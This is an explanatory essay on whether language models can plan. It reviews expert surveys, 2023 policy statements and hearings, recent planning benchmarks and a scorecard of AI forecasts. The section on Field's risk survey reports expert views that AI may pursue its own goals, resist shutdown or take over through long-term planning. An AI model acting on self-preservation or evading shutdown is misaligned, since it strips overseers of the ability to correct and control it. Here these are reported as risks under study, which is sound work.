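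The results on AGI attracted the most attention. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reported that 84 percent thought neural networks alone would not be enough.

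Seventy percent of respondents opposed halting work on AGI until full safety mechanisms exist, though 82 percent wanted the public to control any AGI that private companies develop. TechSpot added that 77 percent prioritized AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI, which 23 percent preferred. Opposition to a halt is a poor measure of how safe respondents thought AGI would be. Some may have opposed it because they thought AGI was far off, and RTInsights mentions the view that nobody could enforce a halt.

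The results closest to the critics' concerns are in the reasoning chapter, where 61.8 percent of respondents estimated that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, and 24.8 percent put the share at three quarters or more. It is hard to know what they meant by half. In AlphaGeometry, for example, a neural network suggests new points and lines to draw, and a symbolic program works out what follows. Nearly all of the system's stored numbers belong to the network, but the symbolic program does most of the deduction.

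Respondents also chose the properties that a process must have before they would call it reasoning:

| Property | Share who required it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge can be incorporated | 77.5% |
| Explanations can be provided | 72.5% |
| It takes several steps to reach a conclusion | 56.9% |
| It involves a search | 44.7% |
| Its results are guaranteed to be correct | 37.4% |
| It uses a formal system and a solver | 23.7% |

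Bessiere, Hoos and Kambhampati thought the low figure for guaranteed correctness reflected the recent focus on informal, plausible reasoning. They suggested that researchers might need to do more to communicate how important and successful sound methods are. In saying so, they came close to admitting that their message had not got through, even in their own society. But respondents had a good reason not to require a guarantee, since people reason without one all the time. They could still want one in practice, and 71.7 percent rated explainability and verifiability as very important.

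### Who answered

Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 percent, or about 260 people, chose reasoning, so the 61.8 percent represents about 160 people, a third of the sample. The percentages in Russell's chapter are also consistent with a group of about 160. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported the scaling result as 76 percent of all 475 respondents, but fewer people probably answered that question.

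People who answered may also have differed from those who didn't. If AI researchers were evenly divided on whether scaling will work, but the doubters were three times as likely to answer, 75 percent of the replies would come from doubters. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened, but symbolic AI researchers have been active in AAAI for decades, so its survey probably reached many people who already doubted neural networks.

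The wording of the question on scaling is also a problem, because OpenAI released o1 while the panel was working, and respondents could reasonably disagree about whether its training was a "current approach" or a new one.

Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best AI systems. He thought perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology. If he is right, the survey partly reflects researchers' views of 2023 models.

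### Did the critics persuade their colleagues?

A single survey can't show whether anyone changed their mind, but it can be compared with a survey of a different part of the field. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, recruited mainly from authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Only 27 percent agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Doubts were therefore also common among people who build neural networks, and neither survey shows that those doubts came from Kambhampati or Marcus.

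The AAAI report shows a few direct signs of the critique's influence. The reasoning chapter cites Kambhampati's 2024 essay, though he helped write that chapter. Kautz's chapter cites a paper by Kambhampati's group as an example of giving language models access to planning tools.

Kautz also describes a commercial service that resembles LLM-Modulo. In December 2024, Amazon Web Services announced a preview of "automated reasoning checks", which compare a model's answers with a set of logical rules. But Amazon's researchers had published similar methods for checking computer access policies in 2018, before ChatGPT was released. The service is therefore evidence that external verifiers are useful, but not that Amazon got the idea from critics of language models.

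Since the 1990s, researchers had studied how software agents should cooperate and negotiate. By late 2024 there was an "explosion" of start-ups selling agents based on language models. Virginia Dignum and Wooldridge, who chaired the chapter on agents, wrote that it was unclear how far this work drew on the earlier research.

### What divides experts on risk

Field's main question was why experts disagree about catastrophic risk. Field drew up nine statements using transcripts of 42 interviews with AI researchers, and asked respondents to rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives each group's average score for five of the statements.

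| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

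Safety researchers had more confidence in existing methods than the others did, so the disagreement is partly about the technology. But the statements that correlated most strongly with one another were about whether AI will have goals of its own, whether it will try to preserve itself and whether people can switch it off. Omohundro raised these questions in 2007. Field describes two clusters of opinion, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

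Doubts about current methods did not stop many respondents from worrying. Because 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned and only 27 percent agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, at least half must have been concerned without agreeing that existing methods are enough.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity with safety research partly explains scepticism, because the least concerned respondents knew the least about it. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. (The paper's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21 percent, but by this count it was at least 37 percent.) The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The sample is also small. About 10 percent of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and only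 ten of those who replied were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to.

In a much larger survey by AI Impacts, roughly 40 percent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent, according to Field. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants and for the first time included authors from the AAAI and IJCAI conferences, where many classical researchers publish. Respondents from the newly added venues, some of which specialise in machine learning, held views similar to those of the rest, so there was no sign that adding classical researchers had made the sample much more sceptical.

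### How people used the AAAI survey

News reports presented the AAAI survey mainly as a sign that researchers doubted current methods would lead to AGI. TechSpot also contrasted the 76 percent with the billions companies were spending on data centres, and quoted Russell's remark to *New Scientist* that the vast investments in scaling "always seemed to me to be misplaced". A reader who knew Russell only from this article might have thought he was unworried about AI. TechSpot, Gizmodo and The Decoder did not use the result to argue that AI could not cause a catastrophe.

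AI safety writers seem to have paid the report little attention at first. Teun van der Weij noticed that nobody seemed to have shared it and summarised the results on a forum where many of these writers post (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). Some people in the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk, later used the 76 percent figure to argue that their colleagues greatly overestimated progress. They sometimes presented it as a finding about language models, although the question had covered all current approaches.

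The report reached people who write about AI policy and evaluation. A paper on the website of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, cites it in a note. CCC, an American body that advises on computing research, describes its *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) as complementing AAAI's work. These references show that people knew of the report, but not that its chapter on reasoning changed their conclusions.

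### Three public statements in 2023

Two years before the survey, classical researchers had already signed three very different statements about AI. The first was the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio, business leaders and scientists call for AI pause* reported that Russell and Marcus both signed it.

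The letter's argument relied on AI systems being powerful. To support the claim that they were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", its notes cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and a paper called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The notes also cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an earlier critique of language models by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, but none of the planning researchers' tests. The letter also called for more accurate, robust and interpretable systems, which most of the critics wanted too.

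The letter by 19 past, present and incoming presidents of AAAI had the strongest representation from classical AI. Kambhampati signed it, along with specialists in knowledge representation such as Ron Brachman, Patrick Hayes and Randall Davis. So did Ed Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, which apply hand-written rules to specialist problems. The signatories asked governments to fund research on large models and companies to give universities access to theirs. They also urged AAAI to expand its work on safety, but did not ask for a pause. Because only these presidents signed, we can't infer Russell's or Marcus's opinions from their absence.

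The third was the one-sentence statement on extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Russell and his co-author Norvig among the notable signatories. Horvitz signed both this statement and the AAAI letter. In 2009 he had convened the panel that reported that scientists were comfortable about the long-term future of AI.

These signatures are a poor guide to what people thought of language models. Russell and Marcus agreed that the models were not AGI and both wanted a pause, but only Russell signed the statement on extinction. Moshe Vardi signed it even though he thought extinction very unlikely. Signatures are also weak evidence of influence, because people can support the same sentence for different reasons, and the statement on extinction didn't include any reasons.

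### In the US Senate

Marcus testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, alongside OpenAI's Sam Altman. Both recommended a new agency to oversee AI. Marcus stressed how unreliable the systems were, while Altman was more concerned about how powerful they might become.

When the subcommittee met again on 25 July, its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said he had concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He said the two parties were building a consensus on standards that included licensing, independent testing and transparency about the limits of AI models. Transparency about those limits is close to Marcus's concerns. But Marcus and Altman had both supported an agency, so Blumenthal's conclusion doesn't show that doubts about the models' intelligence had convinced him.

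Blumenthal's response to Russell's July testimony shows more clearly what a senator took from a classical researcher. Russell wrote that the models had difficulty making complex plans, but in his spoken statement he said only that they were a piece of the puzzle. Blumenthal then singled out a different part of the written testimony, the story of Rutherford dismissing atomic power, and concluded that ideas about the limits of human ingenuity had been "proven wrong again and again and again". He took the story as a warning against relying on limits and did not mention the models' limits that Russell had described.

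The other witnesses also treated weaknesses as temporary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI tools could fill in some of the missing steps in making biological weapons, but only "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from existing systems, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. Bengio said that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him, and that he now thought human-level AI could be a few years or decades away. When the questions began, Blumenthal asked about elections and Senator Josh Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, and nobody had yet mentioned a test of planning or reasoning.

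The Senate discussed catastrophic risk again on 6 December 2023, at a forum on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Russell's written statement discussed agents that use language models as components. Omaar took a more sceptical view in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, written on behalf of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank.

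Omaar objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had popularised, and compared fears of such AI to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The collider did not do so, and physicists had a specific reason to expect it to be safe, since cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions in nature for billions of years. Omaar gave no comparable reason for AI and cited no results on planning or reasoning. GPT-4's poor scores on renamed problems were already public, and would at least have supported the claim that existing models were far from godlike.

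Omaar thought policymakers had no way to know whether the experts warning about AGI or those dismissing it were right, and she did not tell senators to ignore the danger. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would develop tests for AGI, announce its arrival and prepare a response. She did not suggest particular tests, but planning researchers had useful experience because they had already had to design tests that models could not pass by recalling familiar text.

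### The House of Lords and the White House

The planning argument reached a British inquiry more directly. Wooldridge advised the House of Lords committee on language models, and Russell told it that a takeover would seem to require long-term planning. In February 2024, the committee reported that existential risks would almost certainly not materialise within three years and were highly unlikely to within the next decade. It also wanted the government to focus more on nearer risks and the technology's benefits.

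The committee's conclusion is compatible with what Wooldridge and Russell believed about the models of the time. It is less reassuring than Wooldridge's public remarks, because it gives a timeframe instead of ruling out the danger. It also expresses more confidence than Russell did, since he had not ruled out a much shorter time to prepare. The committee heard from many witnesses, so its conclusion can't be credited to the planning argument alone, but it had received expert evidence on what a takeover would require and what language models could not yet do.

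OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users found it a smaller advance than they had expected. After the launch, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that the "doomer" predictions had been wrong, because the leading models had similar abilities and none had pulled ahead of the others by improving itself. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved.

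Marcus had also predicted disappointing returns from scaling, so the officials' remarks agreed with part of his critique. But Sacks's argument was mainly about competition between companies, and it would hold equally well if every leading model could plan perfectly. The launch was also weak evidence for a forecast, since it showed how only one model compared with expectations, and the next could compare differently.

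## Can language models plan now?

In November 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp reported in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* that GPT-5 had solved 205 of 360 competition-style problems, one more than LAMA, a strong conventional planner. When they later extended the study to newer models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than any of the three planners they compared it with. It still solved 231 when they replaced every name in the problems with a random string.

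In March 2025, *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, by three planning researchers, stated that language models "fail to plan reliably" and that even models designed for reasoning still produced incorrect plans. The researchers changed their assessment within eight months.

### 360 new problems

Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the problems were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The prompt gave the rules and the problem in the planners' formal notation, along with two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, so it couldn't call a planner or run a program. The researchers checked every plan with VAL, which PlanBench also uses. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each problem.

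| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 of 360 | 231 |
| Best of the three planners | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, solved none.

These problems are far bigger than PlanBench's. The Blocksworld problems had between 5 and 477 blocks, while most of PlanBench's have three to five. LAMA's longest Blocksworld plan took 1,194 steps. In another domain, an elevator had to deliver up to 470 passengers. The language models wrote several valid plans of more than 500 steps. At 99 percent accuracy per step, a 500-step plan would succeed about once in 150 attempts, so the models' accuracy per step on these problems was probably much higher than 99 percent. The models that Apple tested in early 2025 made their first wrong move at around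 move 40 of a 255-move puzzle.

Gemini's lead of 11 problems is too small to show that it plans better than the best planner. It had only one attempt at each problem, and a second run might reverse the ranking. The planners could also have solved more with extra time or memory, though probably not many more, because the number of states grows exponentially with problem size. But the best language model now performs about as well as good planners on problems of this difficulty, whereas GPT-3.5 had scored zero.

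### Recipes and searches

Results differed widely between domains, which the totals don't show. The first version of the study compared GPT-5 with LAMA on 45 problems in each domain, as follows.

| Domain | Task | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 |
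| Floortile | Paint a pattern with robots | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Deliver elevator passengers | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet | 34 | 14 | 10 |

Some of these domains have a simple recipe that works for every problem. In Blocksworld, for example, you can put all the blocks on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up, which takes at most four actions per block. In Miconic, the elevator can deliver passengers one at a time. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, so a model could succeed by following the recipe without mistakes. Earlier models could not do this, but it doesn't require much search.

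In Spanner, a recipe can beat a planner. The worker can only walk one way along a corridor and each spanner works only once, so it makes sense to pick up every spanner on the way. The planner LAMA guides its search with estimates that ignore the facts an action makes false, so it treats a used spanner as if it still worked. The estimates therefore don't favor collecting a second one, which probably explains why LAMA solved only 15 problems.

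Sokoban has no such recipe. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a solver has to look ahead. The planners clearly beat even Gemini 3.1 Pro in Sokoban and Rovers. The Rovers result is harder to explain by the need to look ahead, because a plan can usually deal with one sample or image at a time. But the Rovers problems are large, with up to 29 vehicles and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

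The shortest plan is often much harder to find than just any valid one. The best models seem to come close, at least in Blocksworld. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro consistently produced near-shortest plans, both for blocks and for an equivalent problem disguised as a network of points. The paper did not test the other seven domains.

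A much simpler version of Sokoban gave a very different result. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) used a straight corridor drawn as a row of text characters, with a player at one end, a goal at the other and a single box in between. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and an open OpenAI model all became unreliable when the solution needed more than about 25 moves. Access to a planner helped only modestly.

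Monti and colleagues suggested that this might reflect a limit in the models' architecture, but a model that can write valid plans of hundreds of steps can hardly have a general limit of 25. Their other suggestion, that the models miscount the squares in the corridor, explains more. An answer counted as correct only if it had exactly the right number of moves. The squares in the drawing also all look the same, whereas every location in Corrêa and colleagues' problems has its own name. A planner can't correct a miscount, because the model still has to describe the corridor to it. The corridor test therefore shows a real weakness, but probably not in planning.

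### What can random names still test?

Kambhampati's group had used renamed problems to separate planning from recall. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when the names changed, a drop of about 6 percent, while GPT-4 had lost almost all of its successes on far easier problems. This is strong evidence against the idea that models like Gemini succeed by recalling text about blocks and trucks.

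This result is weaker evidence against more abstract recall, because Gemini recognised four of the eight domains behind the random names. Once a model identifies that four actions with random names have the same structure as picking up and stacking blocks, it can use what it learned about Blocksworld. Still, even if Gemini solved all 180 problems in the four domains it recognised, at least 51 of its 231 solutions came from domains it did not recognise. Recognising a domain from its logical structure alone is also an achievement, since GPT-4 had mostly failed even when researchers gave it the translation.

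Other models still depend on the names used in a problem. When the names were changed, GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer problems and R1 solved two fifths fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only nine fewer overall, but its score rose from 21 to 28 in Blocksworld and fell from 23 to 9 in Miconic. Some of this is probably chance. Gemini also wrote many more intermediate tokens on the renamed problems, which suggests that extra computation made up for the loss of the original names.

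In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi gradually replaced the names in Blocksworld problems. The language model they tested solved 67.5 percent of the problems with the original names and 40 percent when every name was new. It never refused to answer, but it produced more malformed and illegal actions. Debnath works at Arizona State University, like Kambhampati, but the study does not come from Kambhampati's group. Some language models are therefore still sensitive to names, although this is no longer true of every leading model.

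Names matter less when a model writes a program instead of a plan. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, asked language models to write one Python program per domain to choose an action in each state. If the program chose an illegal action, other code replaced it with a random legal one. The system returned only plans that reached the goal, so every plan it returned was correct. Within fixed limits on time and memory, these programs solved more competition problems than conventional planners. Some of the models did better with meaningless symbols than with English words.

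Retrieval still describes some smaller models well. For *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 solved problems from ten domains. It produced valid plans for 82.9 percent of new problems in those domains but for none in two other domains. Kambhampati had predicted this pattern for fine-tuning. Gemini and GPT-5 had to work from rules in the prompt, with solved examples only from other domains, though nobody outside the companies knows how many planning problems their training included.

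### Two planning abilities

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang et al., July 2026) argued that planning involves two abilities, only one of which improves as models grow. The paper used 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some test operational reasoning, the ability to tell which actions are legal now or what the state will be after an action. Others test structural enumeration, the ability to tell whether a state is reachable at all or to name a landmark, a fact that every successful plan must make true at some point. In the Sussman anomaly, for instance, the hand holding C is a landmark, because C sits on A and A has to move.

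They did not start from this division. They fitted several statistical models to the pattern of right and wrong answers, and the best one gave each language model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂. The probability of a correct answer is

σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Because the two factors multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If a language model has a 95 percent chance of success on the first factor and a 20 percent chance on the second, it answers correctly 19 percent of the time. A statistical model that adds the abilities together fitted the data less well.

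Operational reasoning improved steeply with model size and when the models worked step by step, but structural enumeration hardly changed. The models were better at recognising landmarks than finding them. When working step by step, they correctly answered 78 percent of yes-or-no questions about landmarks, but only 29 percent of questions that asked them to name one.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues points to the same weakness. They found that a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen was better at using the results of a search than at setting one up. On questions about whether a state is reachable, the model scored 56.9 percent unaided and 70 percent when given a complete list of the reachable states. When asked to write a program to compute that list, it scored only 35.4 percent, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly.

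This may help explain why Sokoban is hard for language models, since a player has to know which states are still reachable after each push. But Huang and colleagues tested only openly available models, all far less capable than GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they acknowledged that larger systems might behave differently. Some evidence suggests that they do. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 images of 28 unsolvable mazes. Without reasoning, the model wrongly claimed that 25 of them had a path. With a medium amount of reasoning, it made that mistake on only six. o1-preview mostly lacked the ability to tell that no solution exists, but this limitation does not seem to be permanent.

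### Kambhampati after o1

Kambhampati's public work in 2026 focused more on how models produce plans than on whether they can. In an interview for a podcast, *Reasoning Models and Planning*, he discussed whether training with rewards produces reasoning or "case-based retrieval", solving a new problem by adapting a remembered one. He also discussed whether it matters how models work if they give the right answers. In July he gave a talk on verifiers and thinking traces at a workshop on planning with language models.

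Case-based retrieval is more flexible than approximate retrieval, and it fits a model that recognises a disguised Blocksworld problem and applies a known recipe. It is also harder to test, because a planning researcher writing a new plan for 400 blocks would use the same recipe. Unfamiliar domains without recipes would make a better test, but outsiders can't be sure which domains are unfamiliar to a model when companies keep their training data secret.

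The group's claim about intermediate tokens also has a limit. Irrelevant traces worked as well as correct ones in the maze experiment, but *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found otherwise in a similar experiment with school arithmetic problems. As the number of operations grew, models trained on swapped traces became much less accurate than models trained on correct ones. The content of the traces therefore does seem to help in longer calculations, though this does not make them a faithful record of how a model reaches its answer.

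### Which version of the claim survives?

The title of Kambhampati and colleagues' 2024 paper states without qualification that language models can't plan, which is no longer true. In Corrêa and colleagues' study, the models had no planner to call and no person prompting them towards the answer, and VAL checked the plans only after the models had finished. Kambhampati's usual objections to reports of success therefore don't apply. He had written in his essay that nothing about how language models are trained or used suggested they could do any principled reasoning. That was a reasonable interpretation of GPT-4's results, but it poorly predicted what further training would achieve.

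A narrower claim is that language models can't plan if they only learn to predict text and then answer directly. GPT-3.5's score of zero is consistent with this. But Valmeekam and colleagues distinguished reasoning models from other language models in the same paper that reported o1's success. They had not said beforehand that reasoning models would be an exception, so the narrower claim counts for little as a prediction.

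The claim that has held up best is that a language model working alone can't guarantee a correct plan. Kambhampati and colleagues said this before o1 existed and designed LLM-Modulo around it. Corrêa and colleagues agree that planning with a language model is neither sound nor complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary problems, and a user without a checker could not reliably tell its bad plans from its good ones. The planners failed on many problems too, but a sound planner that runs out of time doesn't return a wrong plan.

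The lack of a guarantee is a good reason to check a model's plans before relying on them, but it does not show that the model can't plan.

The critics' point about computing resources also still holds. The planner LAMA ran on a single processor core. DeepSeek R1 solved fewer problems and needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of memory on specialised chips, over 100 times LAMA's memory limit.

### Formal problems and open-ended work

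In all 360 problems, the prompt described everything relevant, and only the actions in the plan changed anything. By contrast, someone organising a factory or breaking into a company's network has to find out what the situation is, guess what their actions will do and respond when other people act.

But open-ended work often leaves room to correct mistakes, whereas one illegal step ruins a formal plan. A model's score on competition problems may therefore overestimate or underestimate what it can do on other tasks.

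*Plan-Bench* (October 2026) is one attempt to move closer to real settings. It tests models that process images as well as text and, despite its name, is unrelated to the block-stacking suite. GPT-5.6 scored 73.0 on multi-step planning in physical scenes but only 56.4 on understanding space. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63.5 and 42.5. The questions in the two categories may not be equally hard, but the results suggest that the models had more trouble working out how things were arranged than choosing the steps.

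Given an accurate description of a problem, the best models can now do much of the work of assembling actions into a plan, which the models of 2023 did badly. Competition problems can't test whether models can produce such a description themselves in a situation nobody has formalised.

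## Which of the other predictions held up?

Critics and supporters of language models have both claimed that events proved them right. A fair comparison counts a forecast from either side if its author gave a date, an outsider can check the outcome, and nobody knew the outcome at the time. A description of a current failure doesn't count, even if it is accurate. Arkoudas's 2023 report that GPT-4 had solved none of his 21 problems was such a description, whereas Marcus made a forecast when he wrote that AI would not be able to follow a film in 2029.

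Rodney Brooks has marked his own predictions in a similar way since 2018. He labels each one "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as after 2049. He reviews them every January (Brooks, 2023).

The rule excludes the best-known claim in the debate. In his March 2022 Nautilus essay, Marcus wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He hedged the claim and gave no date. If he meant that progress would soon stall, he was wrong. If he meant that bigger models alone would not lead to AGI, as he later told Communications of the ACM, nobody has refuted him, because developers have not only built bigger models but also changed how they train them and which tools they give them. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus said that comments by industry insiders in late 2024 had confirmed his view. His opponents can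 point to o1, released in September 2024, as evidence against it.

### The table of predictions

Marcus made most of the critics' forecasts for specific dates, because he publishes a list of predictions nearly every year. Kambhampati's group mostly described the models it tested, and its broadest claim, that language models can't plan, is no longer true as stated.

In May 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus published *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, which listed five tasks he predicted AI would still be unable to do in 2029. He had adapted them from a list he wrote with Ernest Davis. He offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not manage three of the five. Other people added money, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the offer in the *Fortune* article *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*. Musk had not replied a week after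 the first offer.

At Christmas 2022, in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, Marcus made seven predictions about OpenAI's next model. Two years later, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he and Brundage announced a bet on ten tasks. Marcus then reviewed his forecasts for 2025 and made new ones for 2026. The table compares the main forecasts with some by people who expected faster progress.

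| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, May 2022 | Tesla will not ship a car that drives itself everywhere in 2022 or 2023 | It did not | Right |
| Marcus, May 2022 | In 2029, AI will not manage three of five tasks: follow a film, follow a novel, cook in any kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, formalise arbitrary proofs | AI has formalised some very long proofs | Pending |
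| Marcus, December 2022 | GPT-4 will invent facts and make errors that are hard to predict | It did | Right |
| Marcus, December 2022 | Within a decade, the focus of AI will move from scaling alone to combining language models with other techniques | Developers do both | Pending, partly fulfilled |
| Marcus, March 2024 | No massive advance in 2024 | No GPT-5, but the first reasoning models | Half right |
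| Marcus, for 2025 | No AGI | None | Right |
| Marcus, for 2025 | No single system will do more than four of the ten tasks in his bet | None did, by his own count | Right |
| Marcus, for 2025 | There "may well" be a large cyberattack in which AI plays an important part | AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in autumn 2026 | Too hedged to score |
| Marcus, for 2026 | AI will be an issue in the American midterm elections for the first time | It was | Right |
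| Marcus, for 2026 and 2027 | No AGI | None so far | On course |
| House of Lords committee, February 2024 | Existential risks will almost certainly not materialise within three years | They have not | On course |
| Elon Musk, 2015 | Self-driving cars within two years | None that could drive everywhere | Wrong |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years | In 2022, the two still had different strengths | Wrong |
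| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | No such AI | Wrong |
| Marc Benioff, early 2025 | AI agents will imminently start a "digital labor revolution" | Outside programming, most agents disappointed that year | Wrong |
| Eric Schmidt, 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians within a year | Models solved open problems but still had large gaps | Nearly right |
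| Miles Brundage, December 2024 | AI will do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 | The judges have another year to wait | Pending |

### How hard were the questions?

By his own count, Marcus got 16 of his 17 "high confidence" forecasts for 2025 right. If high confidence means about 90 percent, he should have expected about 15 to be right, so the score suggests that he judges his own certainty well. The score is weaker evidence of foresight, because ten of the 17 forecasts contain the word "continue". He predicted, for example, that profits would continue to be modest and that copyright lawsuits would continue. Three of the ten said that unreliability, invented facts and reasoning errors would each "continue to haunt" generative AI, which would be true of any model that still made noticeable mistakes.

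Marcus's predictions of little change were riskier because prominent people were predicting a revolution. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, he quoted Musk's 2024 forecast and challenged him to a bet, which an investor offered to raise to $10 million. Marcus also predicted that companies would endlessly hype AI agents in 2025 but that they would be unreliable outside narrow uses. Newport reached much the same conclusion at the end of that year in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*. In one case, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Newport made an exception for programming, where agents such as Claude Code had succeeded.

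The midterms forecast was bolder because it predicted something new. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, including its effects on jobs and electricity bills.

Marcus's forecast for 2024 is harder to judge. He predicted no massive advance, and added in brackets "no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5". OpenAI released no GPT-5 that year, and he deserves credit for making a prediction that was easy to check. But his general claim did not hold, as o1 arrived in September and was the first model to solve many of the renamed planning problems. In his own review, Marcus conceded only "a possible asterisk" for o3, the stronger reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December. He also admitted there that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had not expected OpenAI to raise so much money at a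 valuation above $150 billion.

Some of Marcus's forecasts can stay true for years while the models improve enormously. In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, he republished his GPT-4 essay almost word for word, changing only the model's number. Its prediction of foolish mistakes held for GPT-5 too, although GPT-5 could plan far better than GPT-4. Readers can't learn from such a forecast how many mistakes the next model will make, or on which tasks.

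The word "pure" causes a similar difficulty. *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a page on the prediction market Manifold, lists the forecast that "pure LLMs" will still invent facts in 2029, and notes that alternative architectures may do better. If a model that looks up facts or runs a program doesn't count as pure, the forecast may come true without describing any model that people use.

Several of Marcus's best forecasts were about business. In 2023, he predicted price wars, elusive profits and no lasting technical lead for OpenAI. In November 2026, he judged in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that all this had happened. A few days later, he reported in *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026) that Oracle's shares had fallen about 61 percent since he declared a "peak bubble" in September 2025. These forecasts are poor evidence about what the models can do, because prices also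 fall when several companies can build a capable product.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The bet with Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, is the most carefully defined forecast in the debate. The first four of its ten tasks are meant to be doable by ordinary adults: following a new film, following a new novel, writing an accurate short biography, and learning a new video game within hours. The next two, writing a legal brief without invented cases and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, need professional skill. The last four are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and converting arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check.

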